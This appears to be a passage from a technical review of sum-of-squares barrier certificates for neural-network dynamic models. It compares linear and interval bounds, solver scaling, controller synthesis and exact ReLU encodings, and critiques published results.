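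SOS programs for systems with known dynamics can use much higher degrees. Mathiesen and colleagues ran them on a two-dimensional polynomial system and obtained safety bounds of 0 at degree 4, 0.23 at degree 8 and 0.68 at degree 13, but the program failed at degree 15. Such degrees are mostly impractical for networks because of the variable y. At degree 12, each region of a two-dimensional network model has 1,820 equations, as many as a six-dimensional model has at degree 4. A four-dimensional model has 125,970 per region at degree 12.

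The multiplier degree can matter just as much. On a simple two-dimensional linear system, Amorese and Lahijanian obtained a bound of 0.952 with a barrier of degree 12 and multipliers of degree 4. Raising the barrier to degree 20 improved the bound to 0.991, but raising the multipliers to degree 16 instead improved it to 0.997. When they added obstacles, a barrier of degree 12 gave about 0.18 whether the multipliers had degree 12 or 24. The shape of B limited the bound in that case, and raising the barrier to degree 28 improved it to 0.41. They also saw numerical problems once the multipliers reached degree 28.

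In a network program, raising the multipliers from degree 2 to degree 4 makes the Gram matrices as large as a barrier of degree 6 would. However, each region has its own multipliers, so the higher degree can be confined to the regions where it helps. These can be found by fixing B and comparing β_q with the largest increase in B that the enclosure allows at a sample of points (x, y). If β_q is clearly higher than the largest increase in a dense sample, better multipliers may lower it. If the two agree but the increase at the network's true outputs is much smaller, the enclosure is too loose and the region should be split. If all three agree, the increase is real, and lowering β_q requires a different barrier, possibly of higher degree.

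## Tightness against solver time in experiments

Mazouz and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, also ran the first experiments with linear bounds in a sum-of-squares program. They trained ten ReLU networks, bounded them with α-CROWN and searched for barriers of degree 4. The networks modelled a pendulum with two state variables, a cart and pole with four, the wheeled robot Husky with four and with five, and the acrobot (a two-link arm) with six. The solver ran on a single processor thread, and the reported minutes cover only the search for the barrier, not the computation of the linear bounds. The released code, aria-systems-group's *NeuralNetControlBarrier*, passes the programs to Mosek and lets the user change the number of regions through one setting per system. The second half of the study adds a controller, but the results below are for the networks without one.

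### Guarantees for a single step

Mazouz and colleagues do not state the horizon N for these results, and a safety bound means little without it. Their figures are consistent only with N = 1, because some rows have a positive safety bound with β above 0.5, and for such a β the bound 1 − (η + βN) is negative at N = 2. The instructions for the code do not include a horizon either. The group's later toolbox, StochasticBarrier.jl, also defaults to N = 1, although its published benchmarks use N = 10.

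If s is the safety bound for one step, the same barrier gives s − 9β for ten steps. A guarantee therefore holds for N = 10 only if β is below s/9. The table applies this test to the main results. The last two rows give the best result for each system, and all other rows are for networks with one layer.

| Network | Safety bound, N = 1 | η + β | β must be below this for any guarantee at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
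| Pendulum, 120 regions, linear bounds | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| Pendulum, 120 regions, interval bounds | 0.468 | 0.532 | 0.052 |
| Cart and pole, 960 regions | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.042 |
| Cart and pole, 3,840 regions | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.067 |
| Husky, five variables | 0 | 1 or more | none |
| Acrobot, six variables | 0.088 | 0.912 | 0.010 |

Only the first row is certain to pass. Its β cannot exceed 0.005, so the same barrier guarantees at least 0.95 over ten steps. To pass, the larger cart-and-pole partition would need η to make up more than 83 per cent of the loss, and the acrobot 99 per cent. These are not the best possible ten-step results, because a solver set to ten steps would minimise η + 10β and choose a different barrier. In 2024, Mazouz and colleagues solved the pendulum program for N = 10 and obtained 0.999, but from a much smaller initial set.

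One-step figures also need careful reading because a one-step guarantee doesn't require a barrier. Bounding the network on the initial set and adding the noise is enough. In the worked example with f(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(−x), the system starts within 0.1 of zero, so the network's output lies between −0.04 and 0.08. To leave the safe set [−1, 1] in one step, the noise would have to exceed 0.92, or 9.2 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁹. The barrier x² guarantees a safety probability of only 0.98 with exact bounds on the network and 0.34 with interval bounds, because the growth condition also covers safe states in which the system cannot start.

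The figures are still useful for measuring how closely the program can bound the growth of B, but they give little information about how safe the robots are.

### Four times the regions, thirteen times the minutes

On the one-layer cart-and-pole network, going from 960 to 3,840 regions raised the safety bound from 0.375 to 0.599. The solver needed 17.65 minutes for the smaller program and 224.70 minutes for the larger one. If time grows as a power p of the number of regions, then

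p = log(224.70 / 17.65) / log(3,840 / 960) ≈ 1.84

Other rows give powers of 1.8 to 1.9, between the power of 1 for a solver that eliminates each region's equations separately and the power of 3 for a dense system. The ten-step pendulum runs of 2024 scaled worse, with a power of 2.3 from 120 to 480 regions, and the bound stayed at 0.999.

The loss (1 minus the safety bound) fell from 0.625 to 0.401, which is 0.64 times its earlier value. Extending both trends gives a rough idea of how much solver time further refinement would take.

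| Regions | Safety bound, N = 1 | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 960 (measured) | 0.375 | 18 minutes |
| 3,840 (measured) | 0.599 | 3.7 hours |
| 15,360 (extrapolated) | 0.74 | 2 days |
| 61,440 (extrapolated) | 0.83 | 25 days |
| 245,760 (extrapolated) | 0.89 | 320 days |

On the same trend, a one-step bound of 0.95 would take about 2.6 million regions and 65 years. This forecast relies on only two measurements, and it is probably too optimistic about the bound because finer regions reduce the enclosure error but do not remove the loss from the shape of a degree-4 polynomial. However, the forecast also assumes uniform refinement, and splitting only the regions with the largest β_q should require far fewer regions.

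Faster software would also help, perhaps by a lot. In tests on systems with linear and polynomial dynamics, Mazouz and colleagues found StochasticBarrier.jl between 5 and 1,000 times faster than PRoTECT, a Python tool for the same kind of search. Both used the Mosek solver, so most of the difference must come from how each tool builds the optimization problem. The times reported in 2022, in minutes, probably include some overhead of this kind. But because running time grows as the number of regions to the power of 1.84, software that runs 100 times faster can handle only about 12 times as many regions in the same time. The cells of a four-dimensional grid would still be a little more than half as wide as before.

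### Linear against interval bounds

The study's clearest comparison uses the one-layer pendulum network with 120 regions. Linear bounds gave 0.995 and interval bounds gave 0.468, losses of 0.005 and 0.532 respectively. Both used the same network, regions and barrier degree, so the whole difference comes from the bounds on the network.

Interval bounds were supposed to make up for their looseness with speed, but the solver times were almost equal. In principle, splitting each region's constraint into one in x and one in y should save a lot of work. For the pendulum, it replaces 70 equations with two sets of 15, which reduces the cubic estimate of the solver's work by a factor of about 50. The most likely explanation for the missing speed-up is that the program kept x and y together in one constraint. In that case, replacing the lines with constants sets some coefficients to zero but leaves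 the matrices the same size.

Even the full saving might not make interval bounds competitive here. At the measured rate of growth, 50 times less work per region would allow roughly eight times as many regions in the same solver time. In the one-dimensional example, the excess in β fell with the square of the region's width. If the pendulum behaved the same way, eight times as many regions would reduce the loss from 0.53 to about 0.06, still more than ten times the loss with linear bounds. There seems to be no good reason to prefer intervals on systems this small.

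### Deeper networks

For a given system and partition, deeper networks had weaker guarantees, while the solver time stayed about the same. The similar times are expected because the size of the program does not depend on the network. The weaker guarantees are consistent with linear bounds loosening with depth, but some of the difference may arise because networks of different depths learn different functions from the same data, and one of them may move the system closer to the edge of its safe set.

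If a deeper network loses the guarantee, recovering it by refining the regions takes much more solver time. Suppose extra layers double the gap between the bounding lines, and halving the width of every region halves that gap. For the cart and pole, restoring the original gap would then take 16 times as many regions and, at the measured rate, about 160 times the solver time.

Tightening the lines on the existing regions, for example by branch and bound with a fixed slope, would not increase solver time. In 2022 the solver took longer than the verifier, and verifiers have become much faster since. For deep networks, extra computing time should go first to tightening these lines.

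### Five and six state variables

The method gave no guarantee for the five-variable Husky and at most 0.088 for the acrobot, even for a single step. These models are harder because each constraint is larger and more regions are needed. A region of a six-variable model has 1,820 equations, compared with 495 for the cart and pole, which means about 50 times the work by the cubic estimate. In the time taken to solve 3,840 regions on the cart and pole, one could therefore solve between 80 and 450 regions on the acrobot, depending on how the time grows with |Q|. This allows only two or three cells along each axis. Regions this wide contain many kinks of the network, so the linear bounds on it are far apart.

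Sum-of-squares barriers can, however, give useful guarantees for systems with six state variables. Mazouz and colleagues also tested a six-variable quadrotor model with known linear dynamics, where the program needs neither regions nor the variable y. A barrier of degree 2 guaranteed a safety probability of 0.584 over ten steps and took 0.2 seconds to compute. Degree 8 guaranteed 0.900 and took 2.4 hours. The quadrotor and the acrobot have different dynamics and safe sets, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the method gave a useful guarantee over ten steps for the quadrotor and almost none over a single step for the acrobot, which suggests that the network bounds, and the regions they require, are the main obstacle in six dimensions.

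### Four causes of loss

A guarantee can be lower than the true safety probability because the bounds on the network are loose, no polynomial of the chosen degree has the right shape, the multipliers are too weak to prove a true inequality, or the safety bound 1 − (η + βN) is itself too conservative. The 2022 results isolate only the effect of the network bounds, in the pendulum comparison. Refining the partition doesn't separate the causes, since smaller regions have both tighter lines and their own multipliers. All the runs used degree 4, so they don't show how the choice of degree affects the guarantee.

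The causes also overlap, which makes it hard to assign each a share. Take enclosure (d) of the worked example, the best single pair of lines, with the barrier x² and N = 10:

| | Barrier x² | Barrier x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure (d) | 0.265 | 0.76 |
| Exact enclosure | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Changing the barrier alone recovers 0.495, and changing the enclosure alone recovers 0.625. Changing both recovers 0.725, much less than the sum. A better barrier can partly make up for loose lines because it can stay flat where the lines are far apart.

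#### Degree and multipliers

Tests on systems with known dynamics isolate the effect of the polynomial, because network bounds introduce no error. One of the 2024 tests uses the two-dimensional system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + vₖ, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a rectangular safe set. The initial set is off-centre, with one edge at −0.8, close to the safe set's edge at −1. Mazouz and colleagues obtained the following bounds over ten steps.

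| Degree of B | Safety bound, N = 10 | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.014 s |
| 8 | 0.582 | 0.27 s |
| 30 | 0.978 | 151 s |
| 36 | 0.992 | 458 s |

A piecewise-constant barrier proved that the true probability is at least 0.999. They attribute the poor results at low degree to the off-centre initial set, which makes a polynomial hard to fit. That adequately explains the result at degree 4. The first coordinate is safe from −1 to 0.5, so a natural choice of polynomial is a power of u = (x₁ + 0.25)/0.75, which is 0 in the middle and ±1 at the edges. At x₁ = −0.8, u⁴ is 0.29, and η must be at least that large.

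It does not explain the result for degree 8. At the same point, u⁸ is only 0.084. The second coordinate is safe between −0.5 and 0.5, so w = x₂/0.5 plays the same role as u, and B = u⁸ + w⁸ is a valid barrier. It has η ≈ 0.084 and β ≈ 0.004, which gives a safety bound of about 0.87 over ten steps. A search over all polynomials of degree 8 should do at least as well, but it returned 0.582, the same as for degree 4.

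Low-degree multipliers would explain this exactly. On the initial set, the program requires η − B − λ₀h₀ to be SOS. Far from the initial set, B grows like its highest power, and only λ₀h₀ can offset it. If h₀ is quadratic and λ₀ has degree 2, their product has degree 4, and any B of higher degree makes the expression negative in some direction. The solver then has to set all coefficients of B above degree 4 to zero. The default multiplier degree in StochasticBarrier.jl is 2, so a user who raises only the degree of the barrier solves a larger program and gets the same answer. The results for degrees 30 and 36 must come from higher-degree multipliers.

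The same thing may have happened in the random-walk test of Laurenti and Lahijanian, where the safety bound levelled off at 0.8386. They used multipliers of degree 4 throughout. With a quadratic description of the initial set, no barrier above degree 6 can satisfy the initial-set constraint, and their results for degrees 8, 12 and 16 agree to within 0.001. For a network program, the practical rule is to keep the multipliers for the initial set no more than two degrees below the barrier. This adds little solver time, because that constraint does not contain the variable y and occurs only once.

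#### The safety bound itself

Better polynomials would not have closed the whole gap for the random walk. Let T be the step at which a system first leaves its safe set, and E[T] the average of T from some state in the initial set. Until it leaves, B rises by at most β per step on average, and when it leaves, B is at least 1. Therefore

1 ≤ η + β·E[T]

For any horizon N up to E[T], multiplying both sides by N/E[T] shows that η + βN is at least N/E[T]. So no barrier of any kind, with any bounds on the dynamics, can give a safety bound above

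1 − N/E[T]

For the random walk, x² rises by 0.01 per step on average. If the walk starts at the edge of the initial set, x² is 0.0625 at the start and about 1.12 when the walk leaves the safe set, because the last step usually overshoots the edge slightly. The walk therefore takes about 106 steps on average to leave. The ceiling for N = 10 is about 0.906, while the true probability is 0.9884. The form of the safety bound therefore accounts for at least 0.08 of the total loss of 0.15, and the polynomial and its multipliers account for at most 0.07.

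How much this matters depends on how the system fails. The random walk needs time to drift to the edge, so early failures are rare, but the safety bound applies the same β from the first step. If a stable system leaves the safe set only when an occasional large disturbance pushes it out, its chance of failing is small and roughly the same at every step. Its true probability of staying safe is close to exp(−N/E[T]), which nearly equals the ceiling when N is much smaller than E[T]. Most of the systems in these experiments have controllers that pull them back towards a target, so they should behave like the stable system. The two-dimensional system above does, as shown by its bound of 0.999 over ten steps, which came from the same formula with a barrier that was not a polynomial.

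## Adding a controller where the guarantee is too weak

The linear bounds have a second use. If the safety bound falls short of a target δ, Mazouz and colleagues add a correction to the system in the regions responsible, and they use the same bounds to choose it. The system becomes

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + g·uₖ + vₖ

where u is the correction, limited to a set U of permitted controls, and g is a known matrix that gives its effect on each state variable. The network f already includes the original controller. It has learned nothing about u, so the new guarantee depends on g being right.

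### Finding the regions that break the target

The safety bound 1 − (η + βN) is at least δ exactly when β is at most (1 − δ − η)/N. Since β is the largest β_q, the controller needs to act only in regions where β_q exceeds this threshold, and u = 0 in all others. The aim is a "minimally invasive" controller, which acts on as little of the safe set as possible. On a uniform grid, this means acting in as few regions as possible.

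Controls alone may not be enough. Take B(x) = x² and noise of standard deviation 0.1. At x = 0, even a control that returns the system to 0 on average leaves an average B of 0.01. So β is at least 0.01, and over ten steps the loss is at least 0.1, which puts a target of 0.95 out of reach. The algorithm therefore changes B as well. Each round has five steps:

1. Set a cap on η. It starts at 1 − δ and falls by a fixed amount in each later round.
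2. Solve the sum-of-squares program again under this cap, minimising β alone.
3. Compare each β_q with the threshold. Where β_q is higher, solve a linear program for a constant control u_q.
4. Keep B and u_q fixed and recompute β_q for those regions.
5. Compute the safety bound from η and the largest β_q. Stop if it reaches δ or if the cap has fallen to zero.

The cap is needed because η and βN share an allowance of 1 − δ. If η uses all of it, the threshold is zero, and no controller can meet that, since noise always raises B on average from its minimum. (The printed formula for the cap, 1 − (δ − kΔη) in round k, has a sign error. It raises the cap, while the text describes lowering it.)

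### The linear program and its favourable choices

Let x* be the state where B is lowest. For each region above the threshold, the program chooses u, a state z in the region and a next state y. It minimises θ₁ + … + θₙ subject to

- −θᵢ ≤ yᵢ − x*ᵢ ≤ θᵢ for every i
- L(z) + gu ≤ y ≤ U(z) + gu
- z in q and u in U

The sum of the θᵢ is the sum of the distances from y to x* in each coordinate. The control shifts both bounding lines by gu, and everything stays linear.

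Mazouz and colleagues state that the bounds have to hold for all z in the region, which would make the control robust. As printed, however, the program minimises over z and y as well as u, so its solution uses the most favourable state in the region and the most favourable output between the bounds. If any state in the region could reach x* without control, u = 0 is optimal, whatever happens to the other states. Looser bounds make this more likely.

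Suppose the region runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the network there is exactly f(x) = 1.2x, and u lies between −1 and 1 with g = 1. B = x² and the noise of 0.1 stay the same. Every u from −0.96 to −0.48 takes some state in the region exactly to 0, so the program gives them all a perfect score, even though their effects on β_q differ widely.

| Control u | Next states before noise | β_q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.29 |
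| −0.48 | 0 to 0.48 | −0.15 |
| −0.72 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.09 |
| −0.96 | −0.48 to 0 | 0.08 |

With N = 1, η = 0.01 and a target of 0.95, the threshold is 0.04. The control −0.96 misses it, although −0.48 and −0.72 meet it easily.

A worst-case version is simpler than the original. Let Uᵢᵐᵃˣ be the largest value of the upper line for output i on the region, and Lᵢᵐⁱⁿ the smallest value of the lower line. Then minimise θ₁ + … + θₙ subject to

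- Uᵢᵐᵃˣ + (gu)ᵢ − x*ᵢ ≤ θᵢ for every i
- x*ᵢ − Lᵢᵐⁱⁿ − (gu)ᵢ ≤ θᵢ for every i
- u in U

θᵢ now covers the farthest next state that the bounds allow in coordinate i, and z and y no longer appear. The sum of the θᵢ may overstate the true worst distance, because different coordinates can reach their worst values at different states. Using a single θ for all coordinates avoids this. In the example, the program centres the next states on 0 and returns −0.72.

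### Nearness to the minimum and convexity

A control of −0.48 still gives a lower β_q than the worst-case answer. The states that end up farthest from 0 under this control start near 0.8, where B is already high, and B still falls at the next step. The 2022 argument for the linear program does not account for this because it compares the worst next state with the lowest B anywhere in the region, much as interval bounds do.

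The linear program also relies on states nearer to x* having a lower B, which can fail even when B is convex. A convex function falls along every straight line towards its minimum, but a point on one line can have a higher B than a more distant point on another. For the pendulum, a plausible barrier is (angle/0.209)² + velocity², with the angle in radians. An error of 0.1 in the angle then raises B about 23 times as much as the same error in the velocity, but the linear program counts both errors equally. This matters most when g cannot steer every variable directly. Dividing each θᵢ by the width of the safe set in that coordinate would be an easy improvement.

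Another error in the proof is the claim that B is convex because it comes from a sum-of-squares program. For example, (x² − 1)² is a square, but its second derivative, 12x² − 4, is negative for x between about −0.58 and 0.58. The function has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum of 1 at 0. It is at least 1 outside the interval from −√2 to √2, so it could be a valid barrier for a system that rests near 1. If the linear program happens to use the minimum at −1 as its target, a control that moves the state from 0.9 to 0 brings it closer to the target but raises B from 0.04 to 1.

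For quadratic barriers the claim would be correct. Ahmadi and Jungers (2018), in *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions*, point out that it fails above degree 2 and give x₁²x₂² as an example. The barriers in the 2022 experiments all have degree 4. One extra constraint enforces convexity:

wᵀ∇²B(x)w is SOS in x and w

Here ∇²B is the matrix of second derivatives of B, and w is a list of n new variables. The second derivatives are linear in the coefficients of B, so the program remains an SDP. The constraint appears only once in the program, and for four state variables and B of degree 4, it needs a Gram matrix of only 20 rows.

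The condition is slightly stricter than convexity. In *A convex polynomial that is not sos-convex*, Ahmadi and Parrilo (2009) constructed a degree-8 polynomial in three variables that is convex but does not meet the condition. Convexity itself is probably the greater restriction. For the related problem of proving stability, Ahmadi and Jungers show that a convex polynomial may need an arbitrarily higher degree than a non-convex one. In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) concede that the property used in 2022 is "not always guaranteed".

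A convex B would also remove the need for x*. For any fixed state and output, the average of B after the step would then be convex in u. The smallest valid β_q is the maximum of such functions, so it would be convex in u too, and an ordinary convex search would find the best constant control. In the example, that control is −0.48.

### Why the guarantee survives

None of these errors affects the validity of the safety bound, because the algorithm recomputes β_q after it has chosen the control. With B and u_q fixed, it finds the smallest β_q for which

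B(x) + β_q − E[B(y + gu_q + v)] − λ·h_q(x) − Σᵢ μᵢ·(Uᵢ(x) − yᵢ)(yᵢ − Lᵢ(x))

is SOS in x and y. Here y again stands for the network's output before the correction. Since u_q is a known vector, the expression is a polynomial, and the earlier soundness proof applies with y + gu_q in place of y inside the average. That proof uses neither the convexity of B nor the way the control was found. Even a control picked at random would lead to a valid bound.

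A poor control gives a high β_q. The algorithm may then miss a target it could have reached, or act in more regions than necessary. A poor control can even raise β_q in a region, so an implementation should keep u = 0 wherever the control does not lower β_q. Only two claims are in doubt, that the control minimises β_q and that the controller is minimally invasive.

### Results

With linear bounds, most of the networks reached the target of 0.95. Adding a controller raised the guarantee for the five-layer pendulum with 480 regions from 0.172 to 0.951. The one-layer pendulum needed no controller. The two cases that fell short were the four-variable Husky with two layers and 1,800 regions, at 0.800, and the five-variable Husky with 432 regions, at 0.851. Both networks met the target on finer partitions. With interval bounds, more cases fell short, including the five-layer pendulum, which stayed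 near 0.90 on every partition tried.

Refining the partition also reduced the area in which the controller had to act. For the two-layer pendulum, the share of regions that needed a control fell from 100 per cent with 120 regions to 69.2 per cent with 240 and 23.75 per cent with 480. On the cart and pole, every region needed one, so the controller was hardly "minimally invasive" there.

Mazouz and colleagues report β = 10⁻⁶ for every controlled run with linear bounds, so almost all the remaining loss must be in η. No control can change η while B is fixed, because η depends only on the values of B on the initial set. η must be about 0.2 in the run that reached 0.800, which is four times the cap of 0.05 described in the text. The formula with the sign error would allow such a value.

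If β really is that small, the controlled systems have much stronger guarantees than the one-step figures suggest, since 1,000 steps would add only 0.001 to the loss. But such a small β is hard to reconcile with constant controls, which shift the enclosure without narrowing it. Starting from x*, the average of B can rise by at most β_q for every output that the bounds allow, where q is the region containing x*. This average must therefore be almost flat across the whole gap between the bounds. A degree-4 barrier must also reach 1 at the edge of the safe set. By Chebyshev's bound on polynomial growth, its average can then stay within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum over only about an eighteenth of the safe set's width.

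The acrobot results include a β of 10⁻⁶ with interval bounds and only 144 regions. Dividing each of the two variables limited by the safe set into 18 intervals would take 324 regions, so the regions used must be fairly wide in at least one of these variables. Either the network maps such a region almost to a point, or the published β_q is not the worst case over the region. The second explanation seems more likely, and recomputing β_q independently would settle it.

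StochasticBarrier.jl could do this, although Mazouz and colleagues built it for systems without a control input. Because each u_q is constant, a user can add gu_q to both bounding lines of its region and run the program as usual. The program then also finds a new B for the controlled system, which the 2022 algorithm does not do. Alternating between computing new controls and a new B would be a natural extension.

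### Control with piecewise barriers

Later work by the same group replaces the polynomial with a barrier that is constant on each region. These methods use bounds on the probability of moving from one region to another, rather than steering towards a minimum of B, so convexity no longer matters.

Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates*, look for a set of safe controls instead of one per region. They learn the dynamics by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an error estimate with every prediction. They also divide the control set into pieces. Each pair of a state region and a control piece has its own β, which must hold for every state and control in the pair. The algorithm removes the pair with the largest β, computes a new barrier and repeats until the guarantee reaches the target. If a region loses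 all its controls, the algorithm reports failure.

On a two-dimensional linear system with five control pieces, the method kept 88.8 per cent of the available controls when it learned from 500 data points, 91.2 per cent with 2,000, and 93.6 per cent with the true dynamics. Each computation took 70 to 100 seconds. On a simplified car with 20 control pieces, the method took 1 to 1.5 hours and kept 39.5 to 49.5 per cent. None of the 1,000 simulated runs with randomly chosen permitted controls left the safe set. A set of safe controls lets the system pursue other goals or collect more data, but finding it requires checking many more pairs.

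The 2025 method is meant to find the barrier and the controls together. Mazouz and colleagues use bound propagation to enclose each transition probability between two linear functions of the state and the control. They also distinguish states from controls more clearly than the 2022 linear program did. The conditions must hold for every state in a region, while the control can be chosen. They report the following guarantees over 50 steps for systems with known equations.

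| System | Regions | Safety bound, N = 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system, two variables | 100 | 0.98 | 2.4 s |
| The same system with an obstacle | 100 | 0.96 | 3.2 s |
| Temperatures of three rooms | 900 | 0.95 | 8 min |
| Unicycle, four variables | 2,400 | 0.95 | 66 min |

Without a controller, the bound for the room temperatures was 0.

However, the linear program as printed does not explain these results. The control appears only in the constraint that keeps it within its permitted limits, so all permitted controls are equally good solutions. For the choice of control to matter, the program would have to multiply the unknown barrier values by probabilities that depend on the unknown control, which would make it nonlinear. Fixing the controls first and then computing a barrier for the resulting system, as in 2022, would restore a sound guarantee.

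Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use a ReLU network as the barrier B, which makes B continuous and piecewise linear. They use sampled single steps and a limit on how fast the dynamics can vary to prove that suitable controls can keep the system in a safe set. Their guarantee is deterministic, so it does not cover unbounded Gaussian noise.

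## Encoding the network itself, or a polynomial copy of it

In the worked example, even the best single pair of linear bounds reduced the ten-step guarantee from 0.89 to 0.265. SOS programming doesn't require linear bounds. A program can instead include every neuron as a variable, which involves no approximation, or replace the network with a polynomial and a bound on the approximation error. In principle, neither approach requires dividing the safe set into regions.

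### One variable per neuron

Let z be the input of a ReLU and a its output. Then a is the only number with

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a(a − z) = 0

The equation forces a to be 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Since all three conditions are polynomial, a can be a variable of the program, like y under linear bounds. The inequalities get SOS multipliers, but the equation's multiplier can be any polynomial, because the product is zero whenever the equation holds. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's variables, so the average of B after the step is a polynomial in them.

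In the worked example, write a₁ for ReLU(x) and a₂ for ReLU(−x), so that f(x) = 0.8a₁ − 0.4a₂. With B = x² and β = 0.01, the growth condition says that x² − f(x)² is non-negative. The following identity proves it:

x² − (0.8a₁ − 0.4a₂)² + 2a₁(a₁ − x) + 2a₂(a₂ + x) = (x − a₁ + a₂)² + 0.36a₁² + 0.84a₂² + 2.64a₁a₂

The last two terms on the left are zero for the network, and every term on the right is nonnegative. This gives the exact value β = 0.01 for all x at once, without splitting the domain at zero.

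The term 2.64a₁a₂ is non-negative because a₁ and a₂ are, not because it is a square, so the certificate needs the product of two constraints. Without such products, and with constant multipliers, the smallest β on [−1, 1] is 0.45, worse than the 0.26 of enclosure (b). Constant multipliers enforce a₁ ≥ 0 only on average. For example, setting a₁ = x and a₂ = −x at the two states x = 1 and x = −1 satisfies every constraint on average, although a₁ is −1 at x = −1. The output is then 1.2x, and 1.2² − 1 = 0.44. An exact description of the network can therefore still give a loose bound if the multipliers are too simple.

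### Semidefinite and doubly non-negative relaxations

Researchers who verify networks without dynamics have run into the same problem. Their standard semidefinite relaxation, from 2018, collects the pairwise products of all neuron variables in one matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite. DeepSDP, a related method, describes the activation functions with quadratic constraints. Both amount to SOS programs with constant multipliers.

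*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing products. It describes each neuron by the two non-negative numbers a and a − z, and also requires every entry of the matrix of products to be non-negative. This is the doubly non-negative relaxation. An exact version exists, but it is NP-hard to solve. In the worked example, the extra conditions force x = a₁ − a₂, the equation that single-neuron relaxations lose. Using the relaxation to bound f(x) − 0.6x gives 0 and 0.2, which is enclosure (d).

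Zhang and colleagues tested small networks with random weights. For networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their bound matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of queries. For wider and deeper networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and their solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of queries, depending on the network's shape.

The difficulty is the size of the semidefinite program, which made an ordinary interior-point solver run out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues avoid the large matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and the solving time then grows far more slowly. But the new problem is not convex, and a local optimum gives no valid bound until a separate certificate shows that it is global. Finding that certificate currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large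 as the original one, so the complete proof is not yet faster.

For small networks, such relaxations could also produce the lines in place of bound propagation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) brings some of the tightness of semidefinite programming into bound propagation. Its lines are up to √n times tighter when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball rather than a box.

### Splitting the constraint along the layers

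Higher multiplier degrees also tighten the bound, but a dense program soon becomes too large. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses the fact that each ReLU constraint contains only variables from two adjacent layers. If the Gram matrix has the same pattern, it is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers. A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ + 1 such pairs.

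One of the test networks has two inputs and eight layers of eight neurons, which gives 66 variables. At degree 4, a dense Gram matrix in these variables would have 2,278 rows. If the matrix is split into blocks that each cover two adjacent layers, no block has more than 16 variables or needs more than 153 rows. For polynomials above degree 2, the split can lose some tightness, because the full matrix might need entries that link distant layers.

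Newton and Papachristodoulou bounded the outputs of random networks and stopped enlarging them once the solver took more than 1,000 seconds. With 100 ReLU layers, the dense version passed that limit after two neurons per layer, while the sparse version with the simplest multipliers handled more neurons per layer than DeepSDP. On the network with eight layers of eight neurons, the simplest multipliers gave the same bounds as DeepSDP. Quadratic multipliers brought the bounds close to the true output range but took longer than DeepSDP.

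The method also handled a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, but this was an easy test because the network's outputs shrank almost to a point. Sigmoid and tanh satisfy no polynomial equation, so the program contains only inequalities that enclose their curves.

### Stability with a network as controller

Most work that combines these encodings with dynamics concerns stability. The system has known polynomial equations, and a network computes its control input. The program searches for a Lyapunov function V instead of a barrier. V must decrease along every path, which proves that the system settles at a target state.

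*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) tested the exact ReLU encoding on random linear systems with a quadratic V. The table gives the solver times for one hidden layer, with a dash where setting up the problem took more than two hours.

| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
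| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | – |
| 50 | 45.77 s | – | – | – |

Depth was not a major obstacle either. With ten state variables, a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons took 16.2 seconds. The program found a proof for every stable system in the tests. The tests used far more state variables than linear bounds can handle, since covering a 20-dimensional safe set with regions is infeasible. Using degree 2 keeps the programs small because a quadratic polynomial has only one Gram matrix, which leaves the solver few unknowns besides V and the multipliers.

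Korda also proves that no algorithm can decide stability for all linear systems with ReLU controllers, so nobody can compute in advance how large a program has to be. The growth condition is easier to verify because it covers one step from a bounded set, so Putinar's theorem applies as it does with linear bounds.

In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) used V of degree 4 on smaller continuous-time systems. For an oscillator with a cubic spring force and a controller with two layers of two ReLU neurons, they proved stability from every starting state. Replacing the cubic force with a linear model and an error bound gave a proof only within 0.2 of the target. For a pendulum controlled by five layers of five tanh neurons, they certified a larger set of starting states than earlier methods had.

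When Newton and Papachristodoulou tried the discrete-time conditions on the oscillator, the program became too large to solve, even with four neurons. The continuous-time condition contains the gradient of V times the equations of motion, so the control input appears only to the first power. In discrete time, V is evaluated at the next state, so the cubic force triples the degree. A network dynamic model is also in discrete time but has no cubic force to raise the degree. Its output still appears to the fourth power.

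Korda lets V depend on the neuron outputs as well as the state, which makes it a piecewise polynomial that can bend where the network bends. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) extend this class of functions in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, and also propose activation functions that resemble tanh and softplus but have an exact polynomial description. Letting V depend on neuron outputs does not carry over to models with Gaussian noise, because the barrier would have to be averaged over the noise, and the average of a ReLU with a noisy input is not a polynomial.

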